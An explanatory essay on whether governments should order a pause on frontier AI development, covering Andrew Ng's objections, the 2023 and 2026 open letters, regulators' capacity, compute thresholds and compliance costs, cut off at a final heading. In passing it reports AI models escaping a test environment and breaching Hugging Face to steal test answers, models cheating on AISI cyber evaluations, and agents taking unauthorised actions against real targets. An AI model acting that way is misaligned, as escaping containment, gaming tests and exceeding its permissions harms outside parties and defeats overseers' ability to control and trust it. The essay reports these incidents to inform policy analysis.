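# Who should regulate a pause on AI development, and the case against government intervention

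## Calls for a pause and the case against governments ordering one

A pause on AI development is a temporary stop to a defined kind of AI work, usually the training of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. The idea became widely known in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, released an open letter calling for one. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time the press reported on it, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Institute later counted over 30,000 signatures.

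The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause giant AI experiments* asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The stop was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, though work on existing systems could continue. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, while governments set up new regulators, tracked large pools of computing power and wrote liability rules. If nobody could arrange a pause quickly, the letter called for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter did not define a model's "power" or give a method for verifying a stop.

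No company paused, and no government ordered a pause. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead", although the debate had made the public more uneasy. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, whose executives he described as locked in a "race to the bottom".

### Andrew Ng's objection

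Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded Google Brain and the online school DeepLearning.AI, replied on Twitter as the news broke, calling the moratorium "a terrible idea". He wrote that new applications in education, healthcare and food were already helping people and that a better model than GPT-4 would help more. Critics of a pause have since repeated what he wrote about government intervention: "Having governments pause emerging technologies they don't understand is anti-competitive." He added that it would set "a terrible precedent" and was "awful innovation policy".

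Ng also said that only governments could make a moratorium work. Kahn and Meyer (2023) report this in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, and Ng repeated it in April 2023 in a public conversation with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, Ng says that asking competing labs to slow down is impractical and that the only thing worse would be a law forcing them to.

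A critic who only distrusted governments could propose that someone else run the pause. Ng left no alternative, so his argument counts against pausing at all. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* also observes that companies show no sign of stopping by themselves, but concludes that governments must act. Both sides accept that voluntary restraint fails. They disagree about whether a government order would do more damage than the risk it is meant to reduce.

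Ng supported some regulation and some limits on research. Fast Company Middle East quotes a post in which he spoke up for rules on transparency and auditing. In the conversation with LeCun, he approved of the containment rules for recombinant DNA that came out of the 1975 Asilomar conference, because a modified virus could plausibly escape and infect people. But he thought an AI escape was implausible "for decades or maybe centuries".

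So the objection rests partly on an estimate of risk that looks weaker than it did. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in 2026, reached the open internet and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. Although the episode falls far short of what Ng had ruled out three years earlier, an AI that outwits billions of people trying to stop it, the models did escape their test environment.

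LeCun's version of the argument had a different weakness. He wanted governments to regulate products but not research and development, yet he classed OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development and conceded that whether to stop it was "a question".

### The premises, and what would test them

Other critics added a point about foreign developers that Ng's posts did not contain. With it, the case against a government-ordered pause has four premises:

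1. Governments do not understand frontier AI well enough to decide what to stop, when, or for how long.
2. A pause by government order would shield the leading companies from competition.
3. It would set a precedent for halting new technologies, and the public would lose useful innovation.
4. Development would continue beyond the order's reach, so the pause would cost those who obeyed it and buy little safety.

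Therefore governments should not order a pause. Each premise is a reason to think a pause would do more harm or less good, so the conclusion could still hold if one or two were false. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the danger a pause would avert is smaller than the harm it would do. Someone could accept all four premises and still want a moratorium if they thought catastrophe was likely enough.

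The premise about knowledge counts against governments in particular only if officials know less than whoever would decide otherwise, and cannot catch up. Defenders of the premise tend to leave out this comparison. Reason (2023) objected that the letter's standard, confidence in advance that a system's effects will be positive, demands almost perfect foresight, which human beings lack. The objection is fair, but it applies to companies as much as to officials. The signatories themselves argued for a pause on the ground that not even the creators of these systems could understand or reliably control them. The premise would be stronger if agencies could not hire people able to assess a training run or if legal thresholds missed the dangerous models, and weaker if regulators got the knowledge they needed by compelling disclosure or bringing in outside testers.

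Ng did not explain in the post how a pause would be anti-competitive, and it is not obvious whether one would reduce or increase competition. A cap at the level of GPT-4 would have bound OpenAI first. Some online commenters opposed the letter for that reason, since it would have made OpenAI "burn six months of that lead" while rivals caught up. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected the opposite, that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. In a 2026 post, Ng was more specific and accused some companies of using talk of danger to hold back open-source competitors.

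Evidence for the premise would include rules that burden mainly newcomers, or leading companies extending their lead while a restriction is in force. A restriction that bound only the largest developers and let others catch up would be evidence against it. A leading company's support for regulation is weak evidence either way, because the company would say the same thing whether it was sincerely alarmed or acting out of self-interest.

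The premise about precedent and innovation combines two claims: that delay deprives people of benefits now, and that one halt makes others more likely. The first is hard to dispute for a technology that many people already find useful. For the second, LeCun's example was the printing press, which the Ottoman Empire suppressed, becoming, he said, "an intellectual backwater" as a result. That is a single case, and it concerns a ban with no end date, whereas the pause proposed in the letter was for six months. The record of temporary halts would be better evidence, including whether they ended when promised, whether governments went on to stop other technologies on weaker grounds, and whether the field recovered.

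Ng's two objections to the length of the pause are also in tension. He held that the pause would do a lot of harm, and that half a year out of a fifty-year journey to human-level AI could hardly help. Both can be true if better models bring benefits immediately and the dangers are decades away. If the timetable is shorter, the second objection is much weaker.

Leakage, the fourth premise, was the most common practical objection in 2023. Meyer quotes the technology investor Daniel Petre asking whether anyone really thought China or Russia would stop if the American companies did. In the online discussion of the letter, one reader answered that a pause narrows the lead over less scrupulous competitors only if nobody enforces it against them. Another asked how anyone would enforce it against a foreign government. The premise is stronger if developers outside the pause are close behind and can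 hide their training runs, and weaker if they are far behind, depend on chips that the pausing countries control, or join an agreement that outsiders can check.

### Pause, moratorium and pacing

Some disagreements in this debate arise because people use key terms loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant.

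A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of development, whoever arranges it. It becomes a moratorium when a public authority orders it with legal force. The 2023 signatories asked for a pause first and a moratorium only if that failed, and Ng objected to the moratorium. Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described it as progress that stays rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work such as monitoring has real costs.

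Pacing AI development, rather than stopping it, weakens some premises of the case against government intervention and strengthens others. It sacrifices less innovation than a stop and sets a milder precedent. But whoever sets the pace has to keep judging how fast is too fast, which probably takes more knowledge than keeping to a fixed limit. It is also harder for an outsider to confirm that a training run is going at the agreed speed than to confirm that it has not happened.

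### The calls of 2026

Campaigners kept calling for a pause after 2023. The Future of Life Institute later gathered over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. In 2026, AI companies joined these calls.

In June the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the developer Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human direction. Favaro and Clark write that this has not happened and may never happen. They also report that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates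 the gain in productivity.

They conclude from this that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They expect Anthropic would use the option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A credible pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Checking compliance would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that cheated could take the lead.

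The essay drew sharp criticism. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, accusing Anthropic of racing ahead while wanting "the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the essay a rhetorical play ahead of a stock market listing. Sacks's and Marcus's remarks are relevant to how much weight to give a promise that takes effect only when everyone else has stopped, but not to whether a verified pause would work.

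On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later passed 1,300. Zvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier together. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

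They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party to support it. The narrow request helps explain why Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed, and why both companies endorsed the text. It also limits what can be concluded from the letter. By one early count that Zvi cites, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

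Ng's objection does not fully apply to this request. The employees asked a government to help build the tools for a pause, but did not say who should order one or when. Building those tools might answer part of his complaint that governments don't understand the technology. A critic can reply that a government with working tools is more likely to use them, which raises Ng's concern about precedent again.

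In September, Amodei published a plan for a slowdown that combined government regulation with outside evaluators working in the labs. Altman backed pacing development, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Ng had not changed his position either, and in the spring he was still writing against what he called the "anti-AI coalition".

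### Who could run a pause

Ng considered two possible enforcers, the companies and the government. There are at least six candidates.

One company could pause immediately on its own, but Favaro and Clark think this would accomplish much less than a joint pause, since it would mainly change who is in the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI developers that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

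Companies could agree to pause together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, and OpenAI has said it is willing to work with rival labs with or without government support. However, competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, and Felstead (2026) warns that the law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic described.

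A national government could order a moratorium, as the 2023 signatories wanted, or take a smaller step, such as checking that companies keep an agreement they made themselves. In 2026 the US government was intervening without any pause law. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a model because of what officials found. American states can also legislate, though a state's law may cover only part of an industry that operates everywhere, and Ng has argued for federal legislation to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

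Courts could order a company to stop under existing laws. A complaint to a regulator is a related option. Meyer reports that in the week of the 2023 letter, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, received a complaint asking it to freeze ChatGPT's development.

Only an international body could, in principle, bind developers in every country, so it is the only candidate that directly addresses the leakage premise. However, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a global pause is unlikely ever to happen, and that the machinery needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level.

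## Do governments know enough to order a pause?

Ng objected that governments would be pausing a technology they did not understand. An official can forbid a frontier model without knowing how to build one, but a workable order has to specify which activity must stop, what starts the pause, how outsiders will check compliance, and what ends it. Jungpil Hahn, who studies technology and law at the National University of Singapore, thinks the recent calls for a pause fall short of this standard. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, he objects that Anthropic listed several of these requirements in June 2026 and met none of them.

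### What a pause order has to specify

Most proposals for a pause would stop large training runs. Developers know the size and timetable of a run well in advance because they have to reserve the chips. A government can learn the same facts by requiring developers to report any run above a certain size, and can check the reports against the records of chip sellers and cloud providers.

It is harder to say where training ends. Developers keep improving a model after the main run, and a company could call that work research, maintenance of an old product or the start of a new one. European legislators drew their boundary at release. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter digest of New York Times reporting, that the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. It was therefore unclear whether the Act covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's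 models, which happened during a test. A pause on development would have to cover the period before release.

If a pause is to start when models reach some dangerous capability, rather than on a set date, somebody has to test for that capability, and the developer normally sees the results first. In a few fields, however, governments know more than the companies do. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to come from partnerships with the US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have the relevant expertise.

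In June 2026, a US executive order created something like a trigger for a pause. It told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the government then asks their developers for up to 30 days' access before the first outside release. The designation leads to early access rather than a pause, but a pause could use the same process. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The secrecy of the threshold also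 makes it hard for developers to tell how close their models are to it.

An inspector would need records of what a developer's chips are doing to tell whether it has paused development. Electricity use is easier to observe but less informative, because a data centre draws power whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. The developer and its cloud provider hold the logs that distinguish the two. Evaluators working inside a developer would see even more than the logs show. Governments can require companies to open their logs to inspection, and the EU has begun to introduce inspection powers. Forkast, a trade publication, lists physical inspections of company premises and a channel for whistleblowers among the tools for enforcing the AI Act.

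Nobody has the information needed to decide when to end a pause. Hahn asks what research on controlling AI would have to achieve, and how well people would have to understand the inside of a model, before development could safely resume. AI companies don't know the answers, so a disclosure law couldn't reveal them. A fixed term, like the six months in the 2023 letter, avoids this problem, but the pause then ends whether or not anything has improved.

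Another option is to require the developer to present a safety case before resuming. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines this as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Judging such an argument takes less knowledge than devising one, but still a good deal. The knowledge premise seems strongest when applied to ending a pause. A government could probably learn enough to start a pause and police it at home, but it could easily lack the knowledge to decide when to end it.

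### Hayek, Collingridge and the slowness of law

The objection has older roots in economics. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge on which an economy runs. Much of it concerns particular times and places, as when a shipper knows that a certain freighter is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out this kind of detail, and it is out of date before it reaches a central planner. Prices coordinate people without anyone having to collect this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why.

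Hayek's argument is more convincing about what people would lose in a pause than about the dangers a pause is meant to prevent. The people who would have used the next model are spread across every trade, many of them do not yet know what they would have done with it, and no agency can add up their losses. But leaving the decision to the market would not bring together knowledge of the dangers either, because the price of a model does not reflect harm to people who neither make nor buy it.

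Knowledge about frontier training is also concentrated in a handful of companies, rather than dispersed in the way Hayek described. These companies have written much of it down in logs and test reports. A regulated company knows far more about its product than the regulator does, which economists call an information asymmetry. In the United States, according to IFP, competition leads companies to keep what they know about capabilities secret, and policymakers get infrequent briefings that are "high-level and sanitized". Compulsory disclosure can narrow this asymmetry, although it cannot as easily transfer an experienced researcher's sense of which odd result matters.

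In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek accepted bans on certain poisonous substances as compatible with competition, because they apply equally to everyone and do not require officials to direct production. A pause with one clear limit for all developers resembles such a ban. Pacing is closer to the planning he opposed, because it requires continual judgements about how fast development should go.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that controlling a new technology involves a dilemma. Control is easy while the technology's effects are still unknown, but by the time they are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that control is slow and expensive. Critics of a pause tend to emphasise how little is known early on, while supporters tend to emphasise how hard control becomes later.

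Frontier AI is at both stages at once. People already use existing models in their work, but nobody depends on the next generation yet, and its effects are uncertain. A pause limited to new training would therefore apply while the technology is still easy to control. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. That favours a temporary stop over risking an irreversible accident, provided the stop is in fact temporary. People would also have to learn something during the pause, since they would not find out what the next model would do just by waiting.

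Legislation is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, and the EU adopted it in 2024, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, cites two studies which found that the capabilities of leading models had been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, capabilities would double six times in the two years between adoption and enforcement, a 64-fold increase. That figure is only rough because "capability" has no agreed unit, but AISI reports a similar trend in the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided. In Washington, two members of Congress drafted a bipartisan bill on safety testing in April 2026, and according to Parekh it was on hold five months later.

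Supporters of a pause accept all this but conclude that AI development has to slow down if the law can't keep up. Executive action is also much faster than legislation, as shown by the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models. But an agency can act that quickly only if it already has the legal power and some idea of what it is stopping.

### What three government bodies could do in 2026

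The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a British ministry, is the best evidence that a government can learn about frontier models. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says AISI tested over 30 advanced models in its first two years. Its staff have also stress-tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI. Two of its findings from 2026 are directly relevant to designing a trigger for a pause. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a test score can mislead anyone who does not check how the model got it. It also found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets through the software they relied on, without authorisation, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

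AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and a tester that depends on a company's consent is poorly placed to enforce a pause against it. AISI's own tests can also go wrong. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents under test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident itself, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved this way, and tightened the security of its tests. A critic could fairly say that the government's best experts lost control of the agents they were testing, but OpenAI, with far more money and staff, had also lost control of what it was testing in the Hugging Face case.

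Its American counterpart is weaker, although most of the leading developers are American. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, covering subjects such as cyber, chemical and biological risks, and none was hiring in September. Companies take part voluntarily. NIST has agreements that let the centre evaluate models before public release, which gives it real knowledge but no authority to stop anything.

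The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the administration had removed the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he took over in April, and that his successor had resigned in July. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, some critics worry that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

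NIST still carries an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and has asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, so ABC News slightly overstates the case when it reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. But outsiders can see much less of the government's wider testing scheme. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials declined to hand over key documents about it despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. If a pause were based on tests like these, neither the companies nor the public could check whether the government had understood the results.

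The EU has the legal powers that the other two lack, but few people to use them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that on 2 August the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40 before the powers began. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Tech Policy Press, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Forkast puts the whole office at roughly 165 after an expansion in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites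 a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should be supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

In late 2026, then, the premise describes the American government fairly well and the other two only in part. Some of the ignorance is a matter of choice. IFP estimates that the US centre would need $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, to do all the work the administration has assigned it. A bare version would cost $26 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the next fiscal year, which would pay for the bare version. Salaries are another obstacle, because IFP thinks the centre would have to pay senior researchers more than the top of the normal federal scale.

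Money might not be enough, however. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that if an agency's incentives stay the same, more capacity may only give it better-looking justifications for decisions it would have made anyway. Broughel is writing about agencies that adopt AI tools, but the point applies equally to agencies that hire AI experts. Events at the US centre offer some support, since hiring a well-regarded researcher made no difference once the administration had removed him.

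### Developers' own ignorance, and the risk of relying on them

The best reply to the claim that governments know too little to order a pause is that developers, who would decide if officials did not, do not fully understand their models either. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Parekh reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody had asked for.

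If nobody understands these systems well, it matters more who can learn enough to make the decision. A developer has the model, the logs and the best-paid researchers, and can run an experiment the same day. But it has such detailed access only to its own models, and it would lose money by stopping. A public body with legal access could ask every developer the same questions, which no company can do to its rivals, then compare the results and combine them with classified information about attackers. The developer is probably better placed to decide about one model, but a well-staffed regulator would be better placed to decide about the whole frontier. In 2026 no government had a regulator on the necessary scale.

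This reply does not by itself justify a pause. Shared ignorance is a reason for caution only if continuing by mistake would do more harm than stopping by mistake, and Ng would dispute that. An official's mistake can also reach further than a company's, because a needless moratorium stops every company instead of just one. But a company that continues when it should have stopped may harm people everywhere.

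A regulator that lacks knowledge can rely on the industry's, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking for it. Boeing added software to the MAX, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn that it now worked at low speeds, and they agreed to leave it out of their training report. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

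The failure was only partly due to missing knowledge. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when China and the European regulators had already acted. The grounding went better. During the 20 months it lasted, the FAA reviewed the redesigned software and the pilot training, and took back from Boeing the job of clearing each new MAX for flight. The agency could say what would end the pause because it had a definite fault to look for.

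An AI regulator would start from a worse position than the FAA. Aviation had decades of agreed engineering standards, and Boeing's employees were supposed to check the aircraft against them. AI has few such standards, so experts on loan from developers might end up writing the rules as well as applying them. Refusing to hire from the industry would hardly solve this, because most people who have trained a frontier model did so at a frontier developer. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Khanna notes that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility towards the company. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

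### Compute thresholds as a rule for a regulator that knows little

A regulator can also choose a rule that takes less knowledge to apply. The most common option is a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Several statutes already use one. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computation it will use, and neither the developer nor the regulator needs to predict what the finished model will be able to do.

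For the main training run, the estimate is a single multiplication:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, roughly word fragments, that it trains on. For each token, training uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the error.

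A pause could ban training runs that use more than 10^26 operations. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the limit. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the pause would forbid that run.

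A regulator can check the claim against the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 1.2 × 10^26 operations take about 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 35,000 chips running for 100 days. A company would struggle to hide a purchase of that size from its supplier.

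Even this simple rule requires some inside knowledge, because an official who knows only a model's total parameter count can get the wrong answer. Many large models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should count only the active ones. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is a twentieth of the earlier figure and well under the threshold.

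The line also leaves out several ways of making a model more capable. One is reinforcement learning after the main run, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token and training about six, so this adds 8 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 6.4 × 10^24 operations. The total rises from 3.6 × 10^25 to about 4.2 × 10^25. The model might then be much better at hacking or research, but its training would still have used less than half the computation the rule allows.

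Another gap in governments' knowledge is how a model performs with more computation at the time of use. A model can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts at it, without further training. AISI found that raising an agent's computation limit in a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that was harmless when the regulator tested it with little computation may be less so when a customer uses a hundred times as much.

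Developers can also train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about 6% of the limit, even if much of the training text came from a model far above the limit. Kornbluh mentions that Chinese labs have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. Developers could still distill existing large models during a pause on large runs, as long as those models stayed in service.

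Legislators could close some of these gaps by counting all the computation that goes into a model, including reinforcement learning and the computation used by any larger model to help train it. The rule would then be less simple, and the regulator would need more detailed records from developers. Legislators could also use the threshold only to decide which developers to examine more closely, and base the decision to stop on tests of what the model can do. A threshold is better suited to that purpose, because a mistake in either direction would do less harm, but the regulator would need people who can run the tests.

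The computation threshold also needs revision. As methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with less computation, so dangerous models may fall below a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips lead more ordinary models to exceed it. An agency that has been testing models and reading developers' reports could revise the threshold on its own judgement, but one that chose a threshold because it knew little would have to ask the companies where to set it.

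## Would a pause protect the leading companies from competition?

Critics who call a government-ordered pause anti-competitive have described three ways it could harm competition, often without distinguishing them. Rules can impose fixed costs that are harder for small companies to bear. A pause can preserve the companies' current ranking. Leading companies can shape the rules in their own favor. Any one of these could happen without the other two, and each has a different remedy.

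### Fixed compliance costs

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one. A developer under a pause might have to keep secure logs of what its chips were doing, pay for an outside audit and employ people to deal with inspectors. As an illustration, if this cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20% at one that takes in $100 million. Publishing a safety plan costs far less than that, and housing a team of outside evaluators might cost more.

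Revenue is an awkward yardstick for AI start-ups, many of which live on investors' money, so it helps to compare the same $20 million with the cost of a training run. If an H100 chip, which manages about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, rents for $2 an hour, the chips for a run cost roughly:

cost = operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2

| Size of training run (operations) | Chip rental | $20 million as a share of the rental |
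|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 144% |
| 10^26 | $139 million | 14% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 1.4% |

A rule that started at 10^25 operations could more than double the cost of the smallest runs it covered, but it would add little to the cost of a run at 10^27. Including salaries, data and failed experiments in the cost of a run would lower all three percentages, but the gap between them would remain.

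Legislators can exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such an exemption spares companies below the threshold but imposes a sudden cost on those that cross it. If the whole $20 million fell due at $500 million, a company just over the threshold would pay about 4% of its revenue. If the company otherwise kept 10% of its revenue as profit, crossing the threshold would cut its profit from about $50 million to $30 million, and the profit would not recover until revenue reached $700 million. The company might therefore stop growing, or sell itself to a rival that is already over the threshold, which would make the market more concentrated.

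A gradual rule avoids a sudden jump in cost. If the cost were 4% of revenue above $500 million, it would reach the full $20 million at $1 billion, and no company would lose by growing. A company can't buy part of an audit, but a law can approximate a gradual rule by starting with cheap duties, such as reporting incidents, and adding the expensive ones at higher revenues.

Revenue thresholds also miss some important developers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised money in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion without a product to sell. A revenue test would exempt such a company no matter what it trained, so legislators who worry about danger as well as fairness probably need to count spending on computation too.

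A short pause costs companies less to comply with than most regulation because they mainly have to refrain from something, and the paperwork comes from proving that they did. The compliance-cost argument therefore seems weaker against a stop of a few months than against permanent licensing, or against pacing, where a company has to keep reporting and negotiating.

### Vendor concentration after Europe's data protection law

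The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 25 May 2018, provides some evidence of what a costly rule can do to a market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 top websites in many countries used for tasks such as selling advertising, hosting content and measuring audiences. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among the vendors rose by 17%.

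Economists usually measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares. With two equal vendors, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. If one grows to 70% of the market, the sum becomes 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, a rise of 16%. The real market had many more vendors, but the example gives an idea of the size of the change. According to the trade publication MediaPost, concentration rose in each of the four largest categories of vendor, which accounted for 94% of the links between websites and vendors.

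In a presentation of the study, Johnson and colleagues suggested that a privacy law might have this effect because large vendors have more resources for compliance, and because websites may prefer them anyway for their better products. Websites that faced larger penalties dropped more vendors, so legal risk was probably part of the explanation.

The small vendors lost business because websites stopped using them, and exempting the vendors might not have saved them if the websites still feared a fine. Similarly, a hospital that is liable for its AI supplier's mistakes may choose the supplier with the biggest legal department, even if the law exempts small developers from every duty.

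However, Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. The rise in concentration came mainly from vendors that use personal data, with those owned by Google and Facebook gaining share. The headline figures compare the weeks before and after enforcement, so another event at the time could account for part of the change. The study measured which vendors websites used, not whether new companies entered the market, which research on mobile apps addresses more directly.

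The GDPR also differs from a pause in that it has no end date and applies to companies of almost every size, whereas a pause would be temporary and could cover a handful of developers. The study supports the claim that a broad rule can push business towards the largest suppliers for a while, but it is weak evidence about a rule that binds only those suppliers.

### How the scope of a freeze changes the leader's lead

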